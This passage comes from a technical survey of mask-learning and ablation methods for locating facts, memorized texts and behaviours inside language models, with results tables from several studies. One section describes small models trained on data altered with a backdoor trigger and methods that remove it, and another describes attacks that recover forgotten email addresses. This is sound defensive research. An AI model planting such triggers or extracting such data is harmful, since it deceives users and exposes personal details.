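| Feed-forward | First sum | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| | Second sum | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM | First sum | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| | Second sum | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

Chance accuracy is 1%. In the LSTM, each mask selected weights that were necessary and sufficient for one sum and almost irrelevant to the other, so the network had learned addition twice, once for each sum. The separation was less complete in the feed-forward network, which still got about a fifth of the answers right after the selected weights were removed.

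Csordás and colleagues trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Sharing therefore depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike. Lepori and colleagues repeated the comparison in a two-layer transformer and found that the masks overlapped almost entirely in the lower layer's feed-forward block and very little in the upper layer's.

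The overlap between two masks is thus a poor guide to whether the two behaviours use the same operation. The masks can be separate because the network learned the same operation twice, and they can overlap because both behaviours start from the same input.

Researchers can also locate a behaviour by leaving it out of the data used to learn a mask. Csordás and colleagues learned masks for an image classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, fixing the output layer's mask so that the search could not just disconnect the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

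### Changing a few neurons

Inverting a mask tests necessity after the search, but the search itself can also target necessity. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looked for a few neurons that could reverse a language model's choice between two words. The model was an LSTM with 1,300 neurons (coordinates of its hidden state). One task was to switch a verb between singular and plural. The other was to switch between "he" and "she" as the pronoun after a sentence about, for example, an economist.

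Instead of setting the selected neurons to zero, they learned a replacement value bᵢ for each one:

new value of neuron i = mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ

The loss was the probability of the word the model preferred divided by the probability of the alternative. An intervention succeeded if it brought this ratio below 1. Hard concrete gates with a size limit kept the set of changed neurons small, and a KL term penalised changes to the model's other predictions.

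Changing about five neurons at the subject of the sentence reversed the verb in 88.8% of cases, and changing about six reversed the pronoun in 95.8%. Changing three or four neurons at every word before the prediction reversed the verb in 99.3% of cases and the pronoun in all of them. In the verb task, this stronger intervention disturbed the other predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.208 without the extra term and 0.075 with it. Adding the term barely changed the success rate or the number of neurons, which De Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons were specialized to begin with.

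The method rediscovered two neurons that earlier researchers had found by ablating neurons one at a time. Over 25 runs of the verb task, it selected one of them every time and the other in 44% of runs. In every run, it also selected two neurons that the earlier work had missed. However, the method tests whether changing neurons reverses the model's choice, while ablation tests whether removing them makes the choice fail. A learned replacement value can push the model towards the other word, so a reversal shows that the neurons can control the choice, but not that the model normally uses them to make it. The sentences also came from templates with a limited vocabulary, with only 20 nouns and 15 verbs for the agreement task.

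### Removing a set of facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, set the removed weights to zero. They wanted GPT-2 to lose a small group of related facts, such as that a house is a building, and to keep everything else. They tested ten groups of between 11 and 40 facts each, written as sentences with the last word missing. Their objective had four terms:

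- Suppression pushes the masked model's prediction for the missing word towards equal probability for every word in its vocabulary.
- One maintenance term keeps its predictions for other facts close to those of the original model.
- Another does the same for ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- A sparsity penalty limits the number of weights removed.

They masked only the upper half of the layers and left the table of word vectors alone. In the smallest GPT-2, the average changes in perplexity for the seven groups drawn from WordNet, a database of word meanings, were:

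| What is removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (starting perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, learned mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 4.7% of weights, learned mask over neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| 4.7% of weights, random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The mask over single weights suppressed the target facts as intended. The mask over whole neurons suppressed them even more, but it harmed other facts more than random removal did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that one neuron contributes to many facts, so removing it cannot affect only a few.

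The term that protects other facts was essential. In a test on three of the groups, leaving it out raised the perplexity of the target facts by about 21,000 and that of other facts by about 1,700, because the mask disabled the whole sentence format. Giving every word equal probability is also an extreme form of failure, since a model that had only forgotten what a house is would still assign more probability to nouns.

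The researchers tested whether the knowledge was gone or only hard to express. They removed weights tied to facts behind 363 multiple-choice questions, then trained the model to answer such questions. When they trained only a new output head, accuracy on those questions was 14.4 points below the intact model's, compared with 3.2 points below after random removal. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the gap was 3.6 points. Further training can therefore restore much of what the model lost, or teach it another way to reach the answers.

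Two runs on the same facts with different random seeds produced very different masks, sharing only 3–4% of the weights selected by either. That is still more than the 0.7% or so expected by chance if the weights were scattered evenly. Removing only the weights that three runs had in common raised the perplexity of the target facts by just 7.9. The experiments show that removing a particular 1.4% of the model's weights can make it lose these facts, but they do not identify a single place where it stores them.

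### Asking for everything at once

Newer methods combine the two objectives. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) learns masks for speech models, training them to preserve a task in the kept subnetwork and to drive the removed remainder towards random guessing. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) extends the method of Bayazit and colleagues to heads and neurons, with separate loss terms for necessity, sufficiency, specificity and sparsity. It learns a mask for one fact in one kind of task and defines failure as chance level for that task, which is a probability of 0.25 for a four-option question and zero when the model must produce the answer itself.

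These demands can conflict. In the earlier network with parts a, b₁, b₂ and c, a sufficient set must include a, while a specific set must exclude it, because everything else depends on a too. If all the terms count equally, the sets {a, b₁} and {b₁, b₂} tie for the lowest total, 1.2, so the weights the researcher gives the terms determine which set the search returns.

Leaving *a* out of the search keeps it on in every test, which removes the conflict. Together, *b*₁ and *b*₂ then meet all the requirements with a penalty of 0.2. Excluding the word vectors and the lower layers, as Bayazit and colleagues did, can have the same effect if the excluded parts include the shared ones.

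## Finding the neurons that hold a memorized text

Nobody knows which neurons in an ordinary language model hold a given text, so there is no correct list to check a mask's selection against. Comparing the selection with that of a second localization method only measures whether the two methods agree, as Boglioni and colleagues point out. Chang and colleagues created a correct list by training new sentences into neurons they had picked beforehand, then counted how many of those neurons each of five localization methods found. For texts the model had memorized in ordinary training, they removed the neurons each method selected and tested whether the model could still reproduce the texts.

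### Why a successful edit does not prove a location

Earlier researchers usually checked a suspected location by changing the model there. If changing one layer's weights changed the model's answer about a fact, they took this as a sign that the layer stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, could state correctly.

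They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, which normally ruins the prediction. In one example, about the city where the Space Needle stands, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

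tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A high value suggests that those blocks carry the information.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer to make the model state something false. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If causal tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was high. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

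Nearly every edit worked, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models. Because edits worked at almost every layer tested, success at one layer is poor evidence that the layer held the original fact. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough new term from one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

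When the researchers edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, as in causal tracing, edits did tend to work better where the tracing effect was higher. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

For this reason, Chang and colleagues only removed neurons and did not retrain or edit the model. Removing a few neurons gives an experimenter much less freedom to change the output than rewriting a matrix does.

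### Masks trained on one text

Chang and colleagues split each memorized text into a prefix, p, and a suffix of T tokens, s₁ to s_T. The model has memorized the text if it reproduces the suffix almost word for word when given the prefix. They replaced the task loss of pruning with the loss on this one suffix:

ℓ = average over t of −log P(sₜ | p, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

They kept the model's weights frozen and searched only among the feed-forward neurons. Their first method, Slimming, adapts Network Slimming by putting a mask value directly on each neuron:

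minimize over m:  ℓ(m) + λ · (|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |mₙ|)

Each mask value must stay between 0 and 1. It starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. After training, mᵢ is the score of neuron i.

To avoid the fractional values that an L1 penalty leaves, the second method, Hard Concrete, uses the random gates z of Louizos and colleagues:

minimize over log α:  average of ℓ(z) + λ · (P(z₁ ≠ 0) + P(z₂ ≠ 0) + … + P(zₙ ≠ 0))

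Training adjusts one location, log αᵢ, for each neuron, and the neuron's score is sigmoid(log αᵢ).

Neither method determines how many neurons to report, so the researchers chose a percentage k and took the k% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. The penalty λ affects the ranking but not the number of neurons selected.

They compared these two methods with three others that do not learn a mask. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss rises:

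score = ℓ without neuron i − ℓ

Activations measures the size of the term that a neuron adds to the residual stream:

score = average over t of |hᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖

This method does not use the loss, so a neuron that is strongly active on every text can score highly even if it contributes little to recalling the memorized one.

Integrated gradients scales a layer's hidden values up from zero to their actual level h, and averages the slope of the correct token's probability along the way:

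score = average over t of hᵢ · (average slope of P(sₜ) with respect to neuron i between 0 and h)

This avoids one weakness of measuring the slope only at the end. In the earlier example of two duplicate neurons, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5 instead of 0.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

For the injection test, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They used versions of GPT-2 and Pythia trained only on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and chose a random 1% of the vectors vᵢ, the columns of the second feed-forward matrix. They trained only those vectors on the sentence until the loss fell below 0.05, or a probability of about 0.95 per token.

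Each vector belongs to one neuron, so the researchers knew which neurons a method should name. Recall is the share of those neurons that it does name. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 524,288 feed-forward neurons, the average recall was:

| Method | Time for one text | Recall, 1% named | Recall, 2% named | Recall, 5% named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 36.8% | 55.1% | 76.4% |
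| Slimming | 12 seconds | 39.9% | 55.1% | 66.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 12.8% | 18.7% | 27.2% |
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 7.9% | 12.4% | 27.3% |
| Random choice | – | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The times are for a separate text of 80 tokens. Zero-Out took 8.5 hours on it, so Chang and colleagues did not test the method on this model.

When Hard Concrete selected 1% of the neurons, it found 36.8% of the ones the researchers had trained, almost 37 times as many as chance and nearly three times as many as integrated gradients. But it selected about as many neurons as the researchers had trained, so about 63% of its selections were wrong (roughly 3,310 of 5,240). Selecting more neurons finds more of the trained ones but also raises the share of wrong selections. At 5%, Hard Concrete found 76.4% of the trained neurons, but about 85% of its selections were wrong.

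Some of these apparent errors may not be real errors. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the vectors they trained, so a method could be counted as wrong for correctly leaving some out. To reduce this problem, they repeated the test, training only 0.1% of the vectors. When each method selected 0.1% of the neurons, recall rose to 46.4% for Hard Concrete and 48.5% for Slimming, even though the recall expected by chance had fallen to 0.1%.

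Neurons outside the trained set may also help to produce the sentence, because the new vectors work together with what the model learned before, including how to form ordinary English. A mask trained to preserve the sentence may therefore keep some of these neurons. The test counts them as mistakes because its answer key lists only the neurons that the researchers changed.

Learned masks had a much smaller advantage in the smallest model. In the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, with 0.1% of the vectors trained and 0.1% of the neurons named, the learned masks Slimming and Hard Concrete found 58.9% and 56.4% of the right neurons, compared with 54.1% for Zero-Out and 53.5% for integrated gradients. In GPT2-XL, which has more than eight times as many feed-forward neurons, Slimming found 35.4% and Hard Concrete 47.5%, compared with 14.3% for Zero-Out and 13.8% for integrated gradients.

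The results also depended on selecting the same percentage of neurons in every layer. All the methods tended to score neurons in the lower layers higher. When Chang and colleagues instead ranked all of Pythia-6.9B's neurons together in the 0.1% test, recall fell from 46.4% to 28.7% for Hard Concrete and from 48.5% to 39.1% for Slimming. An equal quota suits this test because the researchers had spread the trained vectors evenly over the layers, but a text memorized in ordinary training may not be spread so evenly.

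### Deleting a text the model already knew

The deletion test used texts that the models had memorized during their original training. For each of two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages, each with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. They included a passage only if the model predicted at least 90% of the suffix tokens correctly and the suffix it generated by itself differed from the original by at most 20 character edits. They left out repetitive passages and near-duplicates. For GPT2-XL, whose training data is not public, they searched by hand and found 105 texts, including poems, speeches, software licences and addresses.

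They set aside five texts per model for tuning the methods. For each remaining text, they set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest, where removing neurons damages everything the model has memorized. They then measured the model's accuracy on that text and on all the other memorized texts. Accuracy here is the share of suffix tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. They also measured perplexity on random passages from the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. For Pythia-6.9B, the average changes were:

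| Method | Neurons removed | Accuracy on the target text | Accuracy on other memorized texts | Perplexity on random text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 points | −3.8 points | 0.16 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 0.5% | −48.7 points | −11.3 points | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1% | −16.9 points | −2.3 points | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | 0.37 |
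| Activations | 0.5% | −26.8 points | −8.1 points | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | 0.02 |

Every method found neurons that mattered more for the target text than for the other texts, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete found erased the most, lowering accuracy on the target text from almost 100% to about 42%. Complete forgetting would not bring accuracy to zero, because even a model that had never seen the text would predict some of its tokens.

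For the same number of neurons removed, integrated gradients did less harm to other texts but also erased less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods at a similar level of forgetting. Removing the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target almost as much as removing the 0.5% selected by integrated gradients, and did slightly less harm to other texts. In Pythia-2.8B, however, integrated gradients did less harm in the same comparison, lowering accuracy on other texts by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete. The deletion test therefore does not show that either method is always more specific.

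The training objective helps explain the harm to other texts. Chang and colleagues trained their masks to preserve the target text but tested them by removing the selected neurons. The loss ℓ does not penalize a mask for including neurons that many texts need.

They also tested whether a single layer held each text in GPT2-XL. Using scores from integrated gradients, they removed about 300 neurons either from one layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading the removals made the model forget much more of the target. With scores from Zero-Out or Activations, spreading the removals worked better than removing five times as many neurons from one layer. The lowest layer was an exception, but removing neurons there also harmed the model's memory of the other texts. Each memory therefore seems to depend on a small number of neurons in each of many layers.

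### Why learning the masks together helps

Chang and colleagues attribute the success of the pruning methods to learning all the mask values together. Scoring neurons one at a time misses their interactions, as with the duplicate neurons. Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, yet it erased less of the target text than Hard Concrete did in both GPT2-XL and Pythia-2.8B. Removing 0.5% of neurons in GPT2-XL lowered accuracy by 46.1 points with Zero-Out and 57.1 points with Hard Concrete.

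The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not separate it from other differences between the methods. The pruning methods also train directly on the target text and have more settings to tune, and Chang and colleagues found them sensitive to those settings. Integrated gradients scales all the neurons in a layer together, so it does not score them purely one at a time. A more direct test would learn each neuron's mask value with all the others fixed at 1, then compare the resulting list of neurons with the list from joint training.

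### Shared neurons or a faulty search

Removing the neurons for one text often harmed related texts. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one address in GPT2-XL, accuracy on other addresses also fell sharply. Poems, passages from Shakespeare and verses from the Bible affected one another in the same way. One small set of neurons seemed to support recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

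This could be because the search included neurons that the target text doesn't need, or because the model uses the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of the poems and books together, which might lead a model to store them together. If the neurons are shared, no method can find a set used for only one poem. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, but Boglioni and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the selected neurons are largely shared between texts.

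The other localization methods produced similar patterns of confusion, but this may not show that the texts share neurons, because all five methods score neurons using only the target text and could make the same mistake. Two addresses might also share only some neurons. The model might use one group for both addresses to produce the usual order of street, city and postcode, and separate groups to recall each address's names and numbers. Removing the shared group would disrupt both addresses even though the model stored their details separately.

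A more informative search would penalize any set of neurons whose removal harms the other addresses. If it found a set whose removal erased one address and spared the rest, the first set must have included shared neurons that did not need to be removed. If it found no such set, the neurons for that address might be inseparable from those for the others, or the search might have failed.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2024) added a penalty of this kind but masked single weights instead of whole neurons. Its first method, Subnet, freezes the model, uses a straight-through estimator to learn a mask for the weights responsible for memorized sequences, and then removes those weights. The search is similar to edge-popup but runs on a trained model instead of a random one. The second method, BalancedSubnet, adds a penalty for selecting weights that are important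 for other sequences.

To test the methods quickly, Sakarvadia and colleagues built TinyMem, a set of small models in the style of GPT-2 that train on either number sequences or Wikipedia text. They altered a small part of the training data so that they would know what each model should forget. In one kind of alteration, called a backdoor, a trigger makes every later token the same. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2, so that the model learns to repeat 2 after it sees 10. The results for two four-layer models were:

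| Method | Altered number sequences recited | Accuracy on number sequences | Altered Wikipedia texts recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete, over neurons | 0.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 63.0 |
| Slimming, over neurons | 25.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 63.0 |
| Integrated gradients, over neurons | 0% | 95.5% | 100% | 63.1 |
| Subnet, over weights | 1.1% | 61.6% | 96.8% | 109.8 |
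| BalancedSubnet, over weights | 0% | 96.8% | 0% | 71.9 |
| Further training on clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 57.9 |

Subnet removed the altered number sequences but ruined much of the model's performance on other text. The term added to the objective in BalancedSubnet prevented almost all of that damage, so Subnet's objective must have caused most of its unnecessary weight removals. In the Wikipedia model, BalancedSubnet was the only localization method in the table to remove the backdoor, although it raised perplexity by about 9.

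Further training worked better than BalancedSubnet in both models, but it needed clean training data and was slower, taking about 3,760 seconds for the Wikipedia model compared with 918 for BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested full-size Pythia models, using memorized texts that Chang and colleagues had collected. In these tests, methods that removed weights reduced memorization more than methods that removed neurons.

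These results do not settle whether two poems share neurons. It is much easier to distinguish a backdoor that repeats one token from ordinary text than to distinguish one poem from another. BalancedSubnet also searches for weights it can remove with little side effect. These may be only some of the weights that hold the sequence, because breaking one step of a recitation can be enough to stop it.

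### Planted personal details in larger models

In their injection test, Chang and colleagues trained only the selected vectors, and only on the new sentence, so nothing in the training preserved the model's general use of language. Boglioni and colleagues planted information on a larger scale, in OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, and mixed it with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text.

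The researchers trained the models on details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. Training text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The task was then to remove details from three groups while keeping details from the other three. The researchers focused on email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

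Boglioni and colleagues judged localization by comparing the weights that a forgetting method changed with those that held the details. They scored each weight by how strongly its change looked like forgetting. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random weight that held the details scores higher than a random weight that didn't. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the most favourable result for each forgetting method.

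They compared three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes matrices in a few layers where earlier work had located facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, while SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, received the correct list of weights and used simple gradient steps to raise the loss on the details to be forgotten and lower it on those to be kept. For email addresses in the seven-billion-weight model, the results were:

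| Method | Forgotten email tokens still correct | AUC | Change on MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad, given the correct weights | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 points |

Judged by the model's answers, MemFlex made it forget the email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did, but MemFlex's changes were no more concentrated in the right weights than would be expected by chance. The AUC was similar for the other details and for the smaller model, and it never exceeded 0.516 for any of the three existing methods.

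The methods differed when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten email addresses. They trained each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized, then asked for each forgotten address 200 times. They recovered many of the addresses from models treated with MemFlex or AlphaEdit, and the fewest from models treated with OracleGrad. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though it had changed mostly the wrong weights.

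OracleGrad's success suggests that knowing the location helps, but OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its loss and in how many weights it is allowed to change. Running the same gradient steps on a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from the location. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments that did not support the assumption that identifying and changing specific weights is an effective way to remove unwanted knowledge.

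The planted location was also much larger than a short list of neurons. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the details well enough for the test, but 5% was enough. They also planted details in whole heads and neurons, and found no significant difference in how well the models memorized them.

The comparison did not include Hard Concrete or BalancedSubnet, so it is still unknown whether a learned mask could find details planted this way. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not always store memories in a narrow location. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorization to chosen weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

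## What to put in place of a removed part

Most of the methods described so far remove a part by setting its output to zero. This suits compression, because the engineer will delete the part anyway. A researcher trying to locate a behaviour keeps the whole network and wants to know what information the part carries about the input. Zeroing can give the wrong answer if later layers rely on a constant amount that the part contributes regardless of the input.

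### A neuron that is always near 2.5

Suppose a later unit in the network computes

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2.5)

The neuron h₁ is either 2.4 or 2.6, whatever the question. The neuron h₂ is 1 when the answer is A and 0 when it is B. The unit u is then 0.9 or 1.1 for A and 0 or 0.1 for B, so the network can distinguish the answers. Setting h₁ to zero makes u 0 for both answers, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Setting h₁ to its mean of 2.5 makes u 1 for A and 0 for B. Zeroing therefore makes h₁ look essential for choosing the answer, although only h₂ carries information about the answer.

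Once h₁ is fixed at 2.5, the unit reduces to max(0, h₂), and an engineer can delete the neuron without changing the output any further. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that this works for any constant. A neuron fixed at c always adds the same vector, cvᵢ, so the engineer can add that vector to the layer's bias (a term that does not depend on the input) and remove the neuron.

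Zero is therefore only one option in compression too. Asiaee derives the best constant from an expansion like that of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to a neuron's value instead of a weight:

c = Σ(kₛaₛ − gₛ) / Σkₛ

Here aₛ is the neuron's value on example s, and gₛ and kₛ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that value. If every slope is zero and all the curvatures are equal and positive, the best constant is the neuron's mean value. An engineer who retrains the network after pruning needs this correction less, because training can adjust the biases.

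### Four replacements

As in the method of De Cao and colleagues, a mask can give neuron i the value mᵢhᵢ(x) + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ is the replacement. They learned rᵢ so as to reverse the model's choice, but researchers who want to remove information usually take one of four values:

| Replacement | Value of rᵢ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the network still work without the neuron's term? |
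| Mean | Average of hᵢ(x′) over a set of reference texts x′ | Does it still work if the neuron keeps its usual level but no longer varies with the input? |
| Resample | hᵢ(x′) for one reference text x′ drawn at random | Does it still work if the neuron's value comes from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | hᵢ(x*), where x* is an altered copy of x | Does the output depend on what the neuron carries about the altered detail? |

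For counterfactual replacement, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 89. The altered copy has 1801 instead of 1889, so almost any ending would be valid. If replacing a part's value with its value from the altered sentence spoils the prediction, the part was carrying information about the year.

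Replacing a part's value with its mean can insert a value that the part never takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on nine texts out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead, which here would be 0. Resampling inserts a value that does occur, but it may carry information about the wrong input. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that uses a single part to distinguish two inputs. Without that part's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it receives the part's value from the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

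Counterfactual replacement causes fewer such conflicts because the two sentences are nearly identical. But the inserted value still contains everything the two sentences share, so the test covers only the detail that differs. The sentences also have to match token by token. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most of the inserted values would belong to the wrong word.

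### The capital-city neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons much like h₁ in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers by how much zeroing them reduced the margin, which is the score of the correct letter minus the score of the other letter. Replacing their values at the last token of the question had these effects:

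| Neurons | Replacement | Change in margin |
|---|---|---:|
| 12 selected | Zero | −27% |
| 12 selected | Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| 12 selected | Mean over other capital-city questions | 0% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |

The selected neurons typically had a magnitude of 2.53 but differed from their mean on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried anything specific to a question.

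The neurons had passed several common checks. Zeroing them had a far larger effect than zeroing random neurons, the effects held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options. None of these checks can distinguish a neuron that supplies a constant level from one that carries the answer.

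The replacement values all came from other capital-city questions in the same format, so the neurons may still carry information that these questions share, such as the need to answer with a letter. Using values from ordinary text would test this. The study is also small, and selecting neurons by zeroing favours those with a high constant level. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that combine two facts, values from other questions did lower the margin substantially.

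Chang and colleagues also zeroed neurons in their deletion test, but they compared the effect on the target text with the effect on other memorized texts, which gives some protection against this mistake. Neurons that only supplied a constant level would probably matter about as much for those texts as for the target.

Zero and mean replacement often lead to similar conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected parts for six tasks in five language models, then measured how much removing each task's parts lowered accuracy on every task. The drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for whole heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the selection method. Neurons looked somewhat more task-specific under mean replacement. With one selection method, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 36.1 points more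 than removing another task's neurons under mean replacement, compared with 29.4 points under zero replacement.

How Li and Subramani selected the parts may explain much of this agreement. They scored each part by multiplying the difference between its values on an original and an altered input by a measure of how strongly the output responds to it. A neuron with a nearly constant value scores close to zero, so their method would rarely select neurons like Yavuz's. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares replacements for neurons with high attribution scores, in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. In three domains, setting the top 0.1% of neurons to their mean values lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 8.0 points in the neurons' own domain and by less than a point elsewhere.

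### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To measure the first with as little of the second as possible, they replace the part with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of L(model with the part set to a, full model)

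Optimal ablation replaces the removed part with the constant that minimizes the loss L, the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and ablated models. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the part's mean output. The mean is itself the best constant if the loss is a squared error and the model's output depends linearly on the part, but language models are far from linear. Network Slimming has a similar effect, because when a filter's scaling factor c reaches zero, the learned shift d remains as a constant output.

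No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average loss when the part has the value a on every input, so that a* is the value that minimizes g. Zero and mean replacement give g(0) and g(mean), neither of which can be lower than g(a*). Resampling uses many values, chosen independently of the input, so its loss is an average of g over those values. If half of them give a loss of 0.2 and half give 0.8, resampling gives 0.5, while the best constant gives 0.2 or less. The argument does not cover counterfactual replacement, whose value depends on the input.

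The constant a* carries no information about the input to later layers, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under zero, mean or resample replacement to spoofing. They measured this for the 156 heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median part, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zeroing, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean replacement. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss from zeroing a typical part.

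They then searched for circuits among GPT-2's 32,491 connections, learning the mask and the constants together. They updated a constant only on draws in which the gate was fully closed, because otherwise it could have ended up working well only when blended with the part's real output. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the same sentences, learned constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampling.

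Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because optimal ablation never gives a fixed circuit a higher loss than means or resampling do. A comparison with a circuit that other researchers worked out by hand is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below the manual circuit's. Under the other replacements, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% below the manual circuit's. If the manual circuit contains the important parts, the other replacements made it look much worse than it was.

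Fitting constants also gives the search more freedom, so it might produce a behaviour that the selected parts did not have. Li and Janson checked this by fitting constants to random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. The average loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for circuits found by the search. This was lower than the random circuits' loss with means (4.53), but the constants alone did not come close to reproducing the behaviour. Li and Janson did not search jointly for a mask and constants in an untrained network, which would show how much the two can create together.

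Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task. Optimal ablation also cannot remove spoofing completely, because there is no neutral constant to substitute for a part if every value it can take carries definite information about the input.

### How the replacement changes the mask

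The replacement affects the search itself as well as the test afterwards. From the masking formula, the slope of the loss with respect to a mask value is

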